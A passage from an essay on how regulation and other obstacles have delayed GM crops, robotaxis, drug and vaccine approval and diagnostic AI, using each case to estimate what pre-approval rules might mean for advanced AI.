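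Even with approval, Golden Rice might not have reached the children who needed it. *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*, WashU's summary of a later study by Stone, reports that most families at risk of vitamin A deficiency cannot grow the rice themselves. They would have to buy it from commercial farmers, who gain nothing from the extra vitamin A unless someone pays them more for it.

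### Who would have gained

The contrast with GM maize in the Philippines suggests that farmers' interests matter a great deal. Manila Bulletin reports that GM maize has spread from about 11,000 hectares to 741,000 in a little over two decades. A survey presented at the judges' workshop found that Bt maize had raised farm productivity by 30% on average. Hundreds of thousands of farmers would have noticed if a court had taken it away. By contrast, the people who would benefit most from Golden Rice are small children in poor families, few of whom know it exists.

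Large benefits can also be spread too thinly to attract political support. China issued safety certificates for a Bt rice in 2009 but had not allowed farmers to grow it ten years later. Jin, Drabik and colleagues (2019), in *The Cost of Postponement of Bt Rice Commercialization in China*, attribute this to politics and put the cost at $12 billion a year, which is under $9 for each person in China. For Europe, *Impacts of accelerating agricultural R&D transfer on global food security* puts the annual cost of slow adoption at up to $18.5 billion, or about $41 per person. In the same model, Brazil gains from the delay because it already exports GM crops and would face more competition if others grew them.

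Europeans could also refuse to grow GM crops without giving up their benefits entirely. Europe's livestock farmers buy tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, most of it GM and from the Americas, so European consumers eat meat from animals raised on crops that European farmers are mostly not allowed to plant. Capsules and fortified foods can supply vitamin A, and deficiency has declined in the Philippines without Golden Rice. Wesseler and Zilberman respond that these alternatives are likely to cost more, and that deficiency remains common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

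India halted a Bt eggplant in 2010, but this did not stop neighbouring Bangladesh, where farmers have grown one since 2014.

### Europe's new rules on gene editing

Gene editing alters a plant's existing DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that edited plants fell under the same rules as older GM crops. The European Commission proposed exempting many edited plants from those rules in July 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and national governments reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. The Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026.

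The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* describes two categories of plants. Those with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced will count as ordinary plants once authorities verify them, although their seed bags must carry a label. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment, authorisation, labels and tracing, and member states can ban farmers from growing them.

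Most of the law will apply after a two-year transition, from about the middle of 2028, according to Calea Europeană's *Noi tehnici genomice*. The lighter rules will therefore have taken almost eight years from the court's ruling to be adopted and about ten to take effect. Nearly five of those years passed before the Commission proposed them. At the Parliament's request, the rules exclude plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides, the two traits found in most maize, soybean and cotton grown in the United States.

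## Self-driving cars

European farmers could have planted far more GM maize after 1998 if governments had let them. For self-driving cars, it is harder to say when lack of permission became the obstacle, because for years after their first public demonstrations the cars did not drive well enough to carry passengers without a human driver.

Engineers grade automation by how much a human still has to do. At Level 2, which several carmakers sell, the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch the road. At Level 4, the car does all the driving with nobody supervising, but only in certain places and conditions. A robotaxi is a Level 4 car that carries paying passengers. Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere a person can, do not exist.

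### Promises and what was running

Google began its self-driving project in 2009 and turned it into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Both belong to Alphabet. Google and its competitors made many promises with deadlines.

| Promise | Due | What was running by then |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use the cars within five years | 2017 | Waymo gave rides to selected families near Phoenix, with an employee at the wheel |
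| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such trip had taken place |
| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis in dense cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise was still testing with safety drivers |
| Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None |
| Ford, 2016: a driverless taxi without a steering wheel | 2021 | None, and Ford closed its self-driving venture the next year |
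| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million rides a day | About 2022 | Small services in Phoenix and San Francisco |

Regulators had little to do with these failures. Arizona welcomed the cars. In March 2018 its governor explicitly allowed them on public roads with nobody inside, so any company with a working robotaxi could have started there.

In October 2015, six years after Waymo began as a Google project, a blind man rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of its cars. The car was not yet dependable enough to make thousands of such trips, and it took another five years to open a driverless service to the public, in the Phoenix area in October 2020. Waymo has spent the six years since then expanding the service to other cities.

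### The service in late 2026

Waymo's expansion across the United States has sped up in 2026. It served six metropolitan areas in February and had reached 14 cities by September, when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) counts 15 by the end of October, with London and Tokyo planned. That month, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The fleet is still small compared with what was once promised. A recall in December 2025 covered about 3,000 Waymo vehicles, and the company has added more since.

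Waymo's rides have grown more slowly than the area it serves. It gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* suggested that at this rate it could reach a million a week by early 2026. In February 2026 it was giving a little over 400,000. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the most detailed recent figures, which come from California's regulator. Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the weekly peak in April.

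Part of the slowdown was Waymo's own decision to stop using freeways from the spring until the end of July, a gap of more than two months. The cars also still need human help. Remote staff helped stopped cars in California about 162,000 times between July and September, or roughly four times per 100 rides.

Robotaxis remain a tiny part of American transport. Waymo drove 33 million miles in California in those three months. Even if it drove the same distance in all its other states combined, at that rate it would account for only about 0.01% of the roughly three trillion miles that Americans drive each year.

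The business also loses money. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and some smaller ventures, took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, or $5.50 for every dollar of revenue (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo can afford this for a while, since it raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. But it must buy another car for every few dozen daily rides it adds, so it cannot spread the way a chatbot does, even with every permit it wants.

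### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Before letting a car drive itself, a cautious regulator might ask for proof that it kills no more people than human drivers do. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving that proof would take.

Suppose that a car has a probability F of causing a death in any given mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be confident to degree C that the true rate is no higher than F, the car must complete enough miles without a death that a car with rate F would have managed it only 1 − C of the time:

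n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − F)

When F is very small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3.0, so the formula reduces to

n ≈ 3.0 ÷ F

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3.0 divided by that rate) to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2015, Google's 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles in six years.

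The required distance is at least 275 million miles. It rises to about 435 million if one person dies during the test and about 580 million if two die. Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring a car's death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below the human rate, would require 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

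Driverless Future, a blog, argues that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people for reasons unrelated to the driver. This would lengthen the test by about 9%. Another correction would shorten it. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so a fleet that drove exactly as well as people would be in more crashes per mile than the national rate, which is total crashes divided by total miles driven. This correction is smaller for fatal crashes, which more often involve a single vehicle, but it could still shorten the test considerably. Neither correction changes the conclusion that a developer cannot prove its cars safe in this way before selling rides.

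Waymo has now nearly covered the distance anyway. By June 2026, almost six years after the Phoenix service opened, its cars had driven 271 million miles with no human at the wheel. At the 2013 death rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash, in January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. Waymo accepts that it still has too few miles for a statistical test of deaths alone.

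### Injuries and insurance claims

Operators avoid the problem by measuring events that are more common than deaths. Americans report about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, 70 times the number of deaths, so the same formula requires only about 3.9 million miles without an injury. In a RAND statement that Fortune (2016) quoted, Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not allow any statistical conclusion about safety. That was right about deaths but too pessimistic about injuries, provided the cars are much safer than human drivers.

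Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reports that the company passed one million driverless miles in January 2023, so even the evidence about injuries came well after the first public rides. Waymo had started the service based on what it calls a safety case, a structured argument, backed by simulation and test results, that no unreasonable risk remains. No American regulator required a statistical comparison with human drivers beforehand.

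The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined insurance claims over 3.8 million miles and found none for bodily injury. Larger studies have followed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, published the most important independent one in July 2026 and summarized it in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| Study by | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result |
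|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271 million, to June 2026 | Human drivers in the same areas, without freeways | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–24 | 222 billion miles of human driving in the same four cities | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Swiss Re, with Waymo | 25 million | Insured cars of model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% fewer claims for property damage, 90% fewer for injury |

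The 95% reduction in Waymo's data means its cars had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The independent study draws on fewer crashes. It counted 64 that were serious enough for a person to report, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers.

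These comparisons have several weaknesses. A third of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would do better than that average. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that during the years the IIHS study covered, Waymo's cars did not use freeways and often drove with nobody inside to be hurt. The share of empty miles has since grown, reaching 48% in California in the third quarter of 2026.

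Empty cars probably do not explain Waymo's 82% drop in injury crashes, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the seat, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%. The close agreement between Waymo and IIHS on injuries is only partly reassuring, because both relied on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on city streets is strong, but it does not extend to robotaxis in general, because other operators do not publish their mileage and outsiders cannot calculate how often their cars crash.

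### What two accidents did to the industry

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her, and the employee at the wheel was looking at a phone.

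After the accident in Arizona, Uber stopped testing everywhere, and a week later the governor suspended its right to test in the state. Toyota and Nvidia also paused their tests. Boston asked the start-up nuTonomy to stop, then let it resume in April 2018. Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, after nine months, and sold its self-driving division two years later. Waymo kept testing, and in December 2018 it began charging passengers near Phoenix, Arizona, though still with employees at the wheel.

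The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what happened by failing to draw attention to the dragging.

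Cruise then halted its driverless cars in every other state. It resumed supervised driving in Phoenix in the spring of 2024, but General Motors gave up on robotaxis that December after spending more than $10 billion. After the suspension, Cruise never again carried passengers without a driver.

Waymo lost very little from the Cruise accident. California allowed Waymo to charge for rides in Los Angeles only five months later, and its weekly rides across the country grew 25-fold between May 2023 and April 2025, which includes the whole Cruise affair. Waymo may even have gained when its main competitor disappeared.

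After these accidents, Arizona and California each punished one company without restricting self-driving cars in general, whereas after Three Mile Island regulators imposed new requirements on every company's nuclear reactors. The states could do this because permits belong to individual operators, and because another operator could show a better record. This is only moderate evidence against Klee's expectation that a publicised accident will set a whole technology back by decades, because each accident hurt one person. A software fault that killed dozens of people at once in one company's cars might make the public distrust every company's cars.

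### Drivers' unions and the right to refuse

New York is the clearest case of labour politics keeping robotaxis out. State law has long required a driver to keep a hand on the wheel, so the legislature would have to change the law to allow a driverless service. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting cities such as Buffalo and Albany opt into driverless pilots, for which companies would pay a $1 million fee. She dropped the plan in February, before lawmakers had formally considered it. Streetsblog Empire State's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* attributes the withdrawal to an unusual alliance of unions, safety campaigners and the Independent Drivers Guild, an Uber-backed drivers' organisation. Two legislators also introduced a bill to ban robotaxis.

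Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, blames the city's mayor and taxi lobby as well as the unions. Money does not seem to have decided the outcome. Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, reports heavy lobbying in the first half of the year. Nearly all the spending was Uber's, mostly for lobbying about car insurance, while Waymo spent about $1.1 million. Waymo has since paid for a new campaign group whose advisers include a former City Council speaker and a former head of the state's motor vehicle department.

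In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle and studying the effects on jobs before allowing anything more. The Teamsters, a union that represents many American drivers, supported the proposal.

Drivers' unions have done less well in California than in New York, even though California's politicians are at least as friendly to labour. In 2023 and 2024 the legislature passed a Teamsters-backed bill to require a trained human in every heavy self-driving truck, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it both times. In August 2026 the state approved Waymo's expansion into 18 counties, including Sacramento and San Diego.

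The main difference between New York and California is the law each started with. New York forbids driverless cars unless the state changes its law, so opponents only had to stop a proposal. California already had a system for granting permits, so opponents there had to get a new restriction past the governor. *Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI* predicted that professionals would keep AI out because they belong to the same class as legislators and civil servants. Taxi drivers don't belong to that class, yet they won in New York, so existing law seems to have mattered more than social standing. If so, doctors and lawyers are in a strong position, because the law already forbids unlicensed practice and they only have to defend it.

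Unions and their allies can also secure jobs without a ban. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* describes a law Newsom signed in 2026 that requires operators to use remote drivers who are based in the United States and hold American licences. This followed Waymo's disclosure that it had been using remote staff in other countries. The law also requires local technicians who can go to a stranded car. These rules raise the cost of each ride but still allow the cars to operate.

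The same law lets local authorities penalise an operator whose car blocks an ambulance or fire engine for more than 30 minutes. In December 2025, a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. On 4 July 2026, some of its cars ran out of charge in heavy traffic and crews had to tow them. In Austin, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting. Crash statistics miss most of this harm because a stopped car can block a road without hitting anyone. The new rules do not take effect until July 2028.

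### Federal rules

The United States does not require federal approval before self-driving systems are sold. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Since 2021 the agency has required operators to report crashes. In July 2026 it told them to keep their cars from obstructing emergency crews, after finding what it called "a clear pattern" of interference.

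Federal rules have held back self-driving cars without a steering wheel and pedals much more than other self-driving cars. The safety standards were written for cars with these controls, so a car without them needs an exemption, and each manufacturer can normally get exemptions for no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2017 to raise the limit to 100,000, but the Senate never voted on it. General Motors applied for an exemption in 2022 for the Origin, a Cruise robotaxi with no driver's seat. GM was still waiting for a decision when it abandoned the Origin in 2024, partly because of the regulatory uncertainty. Waymo avoided the problem by adapting ordinary cars and keeping the steering wheel.

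Britain chose to require approval before companies deploy self-driving vehicles. A 2024 law creates a system for authorising the vehicles, but the government does not expect the law to be fully in force until the second half of 2027, and companies that want to start sooner need permission for a pilot. Regulation will therefore cause part of the wait in London, however well the cars drive.

### Was the regulatory delay five years?

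Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that regulation delayed Waymo by "about five years," but he gave no dates or calculation. One way to check this is to compare, for each city, the date Waymo first trusted its cars to drive without a human with the date it could sell rides to the public.

| City | First sign that Waymo was ready | Driverless service for the public | Most that permission can explain |
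|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix area | By October 2020 | October 2020 | Almost nothing |
| San Francisco | March 2022, rides for employees | August 2023, with fares | 17 months |
| Los Angeles | Early 2023, tests without a driver | March 2024, free for the first few weeks | About a year |
| New York | Unknown | None | Not yet known |

Even these figures are probably too high, because Waymo would have spent some of the time testing anyway. In December 2022 it applied to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The state's regulator approved the application eight months later, after postponing its vote more than once while city officials complained about cars getting in the way of fire engines. California had given Waymo a permit to test without a driver in October 2018, but the company waited more than three years for the technology to be ready before it carried even its own employees without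 a driver in San Francisco.

Five years does match the time between the solo ride in Austin and the opening in Phoenix. But Texas and Arizona imposed few legal obstacles, so most of that time went into turning a demonstration into a dependable service. Waymo itself decided how dependable the cars had to be.

The table could understate regulatory delay in other ways. Companies may have invested less because they feared being shut out of the largest markets, and a count of Waymo's permits leaves out vehicles like the Origin. New York also has more taxi and app rides than any other American city, so keeping robotaxis out affects more rides than a delay in Tampa would. If Waymo was ready for New York in 2026 and the state kept its law until 2031, Alexander's figure would be right for that city. But it is not clear that Waymo was ready, because its safety data come from places with hardly any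 snow and it opened in Denver only in September.

China gives a rough idea of how much faster robotaxis might have spread with a more willing government. In August 2022, the cities of Wuhan and Chongqing allowed the technology company Baidu to charge for fully driverless rides, a year before Waymo could do so in San Francisco. Wuhan's taxi drivers protested in 2024 that the cheap fares were taking away their income, but the service continued. By the end of October 2025, Baidu was giving about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, the number Waymo had reached in April.

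## Medical approval: new drugs, COVID-19 vaccines and diagnostic AI

No American regulator made Waymo prove that its cars were safe before it sold rides, but drug companies need approval before they can sell a drug. Some people who worry about advanced AI want its developers to need approval too. Medicine provides decades of evidence on how much time such a rule adds, and the COVID-19 vaccines show how much of that time governments can save when they try.

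### The stages of drug approval

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Researchers choose a compound and check whether it is likely to harm people | 3 to 6 years |
| Permission for human trials | The FDA can object to the company's plans | 30 days |
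| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, usually healthy, take the drug so that researchers can find a safe dose | Several months |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients take it, as a first test of whether it works | Several months to 2 years |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients take either the drug or a comparison treatment | 1 to 4 years |
| FDA review | Officials examine the results | 8 to 12 months |

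Together these stages take roughly 6 to 14 years, and most drugs that enter human trials fail. The FDA's review takes at most a year of that, but the agency's standard of proof largely determines how long the trials last. Companies would probably run shorter trials if they could choose.

### The drug lag

Since 1938, American law has required companies to show that new drugs are safe. The FDA originally had 180 days to object to a drug. It used this power to block the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. But the manufacturer had already given the drug to some American doctors to try on patients, and the scandal helped bring about a stricter law in 1962, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The law also removed the FDA's deadline for objecting and gave the agency control over human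 trials.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new chemical entities, drugs containing a compound never sold before, fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he assumed that the number of drugs companies want on the market, N\*, depends on the size of the market. Each year they close a fraction k of the gap between that number and N, the number they have already developed:

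new drugs in year t = k × (N\*ₜ − Nₜ₋₁)

Using data for 1948 to 1962, Peltzman estimated that k was about two thirds. His model then predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than actually appeared, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

Fifteen years of data is not much to base that on, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. A comparison with Britain suggests a slightly smaller effect. The United States got 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but 48% fewer in 1966–71. That is a 54% fall relative to Britain, compared with a 61% fall in Peltzman's American count. Peltzman thought this comparison understated the damage, because British companies also sold to Americans and would drop drugs that were too expensive to get past the FDA.

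Critics called the result a "drug lag", but some of the missing drugs may never have arrived. Before 1962, a drug took about two years to get from human trials to approval. By 1976, development took most of a decade. If it took eight years by then, drugs launched between 1962 and 1976 would have entered trials between 1960 and 1968, so fourteen years of launches would have drawn on only eight years' worth of drugs. That alone would cut the number of launches per year from 41 to about 23. The actual number was lower still, which suggests that companies abandoned some drugs because testing had become too expensive.

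### Did the law do more harm than good?

Peltzman estimated that consumers lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that companies no longer introduced, and another $50 million because established drugs faced less competition. Consumers also wasted less money on drugs that didn't work, which offset part of these losses. He estimated that the net cost was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

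He also found little sign that the law had kept out bad drugs in particular. The American Medical Association's reviewers doubted the effectiveness of 8 of the 80 drugs they had assessed from 1960–62, and 2 of the 94 from 1964–70. The numbers are small, and Peltzman thought chance might explain the drop. His calculation leaves out products that combined existing drugs, which the reviewers criticised extensively. Companies introduced far fewer of these after 1962, and some of that decline was probably beneficial.

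The larger omission is safety. Peltzman covered it in separate work and concluded that including unusually harmful and unusually valuable drugs made the law look worse. Whether the law was worthwhile depends on how many disasters it prevented. If avoiding one death or severe disability was worth $500,000 in 1970 (an invented figure), the law had to prevent 500 to 1,000 such cases a year to justify its net cost. Preventing one disaster as large as thalidomide would have justified it for 10 to 20 years.

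But the FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law. Peltzman compared a strict approval system with a more lenient one, so his results are evidence against demanding proof of effectiveness and setting no deadline for the FDA's decision. They are much weaker evidence against requiring proof of safety.

Peltzman also found that hospitals were slow to adopt new drugs for reasons unrelated to the FDA. Many hospitals let doctors order freely only from a list that a committee had approved. A year after their introduction, new drugs from 1960–62 made up 14% of sales in their categories outside hospitals but under 6% inside. After four years the shares were nearly equal, as hospitals had come to buy much the same drugs as everyone else.

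### What approval would delay in AI

A drug company earns nothing from a drug until the FDA approves it, but an AI developer could use an unapproved model internally, including to build the next one, unless the law also covered internal deployment. Drug law similarly restricts use before approval, since a company needs permission to start the first human trial.

If a regulator reviewed each AI model for a year, and developers kept working at the same speed, customers would always be a year behind the newest models. At the faster of the growth rates that Astral Codex Ten discusses, they would be using models built with about a tenth of the effective computation. The review would delay the impact date by about a year. Judging by the 1962 law, the delay could grow if testing also became so expensive that developers abandoned products.

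### How COVID-19 vaccines took eleven months

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech gave their vaccine to the first volunteers in April, started their main trial on 27 July and announced on 9 November that the vaccine worked. Britain authorised it on 2 December and the United States on 11 December, 335 days after the sequence appeared. The fastest vaccine before that, for mumps, had taken about four years to develop.

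| Overlapped | Shortened | Not shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Phases of the human trials | Designing the vaccine | The main trial, with about 43,000 people and a placebo group |
| Manufacturing, which began before the results | Safety follow-up before authorisation | The three weeks between doses |
| Review, since officials read some data as they arrived | Final FDA review, to three weeks | The wait for enough people to catch the disease |

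Researchers could design these vaccines quickly from the virus's genetic sequence, without growing the virus, because the vaccines carry genetic instructions for making one of its proteins. Years of research on related coronaviruses also helped. The main risk of overlapping the steps was financial, since a company that manufactures a vaccine before its trial ends may have to throw it away. Governments took on much of that risk by paying for development or ordering doses in advance.

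Officials could not speed up the wait for infections by working harder. In a vaccine trial,

months of waiting = infections needed ÷ (people in the trial × monthly infection rate)

If 20,000 people received a placebo and 0.3% of them fell ill each month, researchers would see 60 cases a month. Pfizer's final analysis had 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in a vaccinated group of about the same size, so the vaccine prevented roughly 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of cases. The trial finished quickly partly because the epidemic was getting worse.

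*Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, concludes that accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines had unprecedented net benefits for health and the economy. This is an encouraging precedent for fast approval, but the vaccines had guaranteed buyers, a common disease to test against and an obvious measure of success. A regulator deciding whether an AI system is aligned would have no measure as clear as the number of infections.

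### Could the vaccines have come sooner?

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Supporters proposed such trials early in 2020. They argued that informed adults may accept risks to help others, as live kidney donors do, and that a month's delay would lead to thousands of deaths. Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable treatment for volunteers who became seriously ill, and that results from healthy young people might not apply to the older people who most needed protection.

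Britain ran a challenge trial only after it had authorised vaccines. The government announced funding in October 2020, and researchers exposed the first volunteer to the virus in March 2021. Of 36 young adults who received the virus, 18 became infected and none became seriously ill. This supports the claim that the risk to such volunteers was small, although 36 people are too few to rule out rare harm.

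The five months of preparation weaken the case that challenge trials would have saved much time. Researchers had to produce a suitable strain of the virus, get ethical approval and find the right dose before they could test any vaccine. If they had started in April 2020 and also taken five months, they would have infected the first volunteer in September, only two months before Pfizer's results. Challenge trials could probably have saved a month or two, and more only if somebody had prepared for them before the pandemic.

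A challenge trial could have shown earlier that the vaccine worked, but it would have brought authorisation forward only if the FDA had changed another rule and accepted less evidence about side effects. The FDA wanted half of the participants in the main trial to have been followed for at least two months after their last dose, and Pfizer met that condition only in mid-November.

Another avoidable delay came when Pfizer, after discussions with the FDA, dropped its plan to look at its trial results at 32 infections. By the time it looked, there had been 94. An earlier look might have saved some weeks, again subject to the two-month rule.

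A month's delay mattered because COVID-19 killed about 95,000 Americans in January 2021. Earlier authorisation would have saved only some of them, because manufacturers had few doses at first. Officials had a strong reason to be cautious, since the public would have blamed them if a vaccine they approved had harmed people, while hardly anyone could identify the deaths caused by waiting.

### AI devices in American hospitals

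Approval has been a small obstacle for most medical AI. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko) counts 1,614 devices on the FDA's list as of September 2026, of which 1,230 are for radiology. The agency authorised 6 devices in 2015 and 335 in 2025.

About 96% of the devices reached the market through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a new clinical trial. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that a 2016 law exempted administrative software from this process, along with some programs that advise doctors, provided the doctor can check the reasons for the advice.

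The FDA is much stricter about software that works without a doctor. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes one of the few such programs the agency has cleared, IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. It can be used only on adults who have not already been diagnosed with such damage, and it must reject photographs that are blurred or badly lit.

Mousa also blames the need for new approval whenever a company retrains a model. A 2022 law reduced this obstacle by letting companies get a plan for future changes approved in advance, and then make those changes without applying again.

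By September 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In March 2026 it gave one chatbot for patients a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up the FDA's review but doesn't permit sales. It is unclear how much of this gap is regulatory delay, because companies may have held back applications until they could show that their chatbots didn't invent medical facts.

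### Do the devices work, and who pays?

About half of American radiologists used AI in 2024, according to an estimate that Mousa cites. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had started to test or use AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. The FDA had already authorised hundreds of radiology AI tools, so lack of approval can't explain why so many radiologists used none.

Weak performance explains part of the slow adoption of diagnostic AI. Most tools detect a single condition in one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover an ordinary day's work. Their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply the training data. Of the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

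Hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis predictor before anyone outside the company had tested it properly. It missed most cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. Epic sold it without FDA clearance, so approval caused no delay, though a delay for independent testing might have been useful.

An earlier generation of software for reading mammograms (breast X-rays) shows how much payment matters to adoption. The FDA approved it in 1998, and in 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying doctors $7 extra per mammogram to use it. By 2010 doctors were using it for about 74% of American mammograms. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a separate experiment, specialists using such software caught about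 half of the cancers, while a group working without it caught 68%. Those using the software apparently relaxed when it flagged nothing. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

Recent trials are much more favourable. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to a system in which AI chose which mammograms needed a second reader. Results published in 2025 showed that the AI system detected 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work. In 2026 the researchers reported that 12% fewer cancers appeared between screenings with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the system was no worse. American hospitals would save less work by adopting the system, because they usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram. AI also seems to help in other examinations. El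 Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* cites an analysis of 43 trials, which found that doctors detected more polyps in the colon when they used AI.

The FDA's list does not record which devices insurers pay for. Software that would replace the doctor faces the clearest barrier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, notes that Medicare and Medicaid (the public insurer for people on low incomes) pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. A hospital that let AI make the final reading would lose the payment, however accurate the AI was.

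Liability is another barrier. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one software fault could harm thousands of patients. Many policies now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR overcame this barrier by agreeing to compensate clinics for the program's errors if the clinics follow the FDA's conditions of use.

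### Radiologists, ten years after the prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most. The number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and a recruiting company counted 7,469 open positions in May 2026. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

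Hinton now says he was "way early", according to Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities?* (2026), though he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. He says he was wrong because he did not foresee that cheaper, faster scans would lead doctors to order more of them, and because he misunderstood the job. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he says his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who disliked people and spent his days interpreting images.

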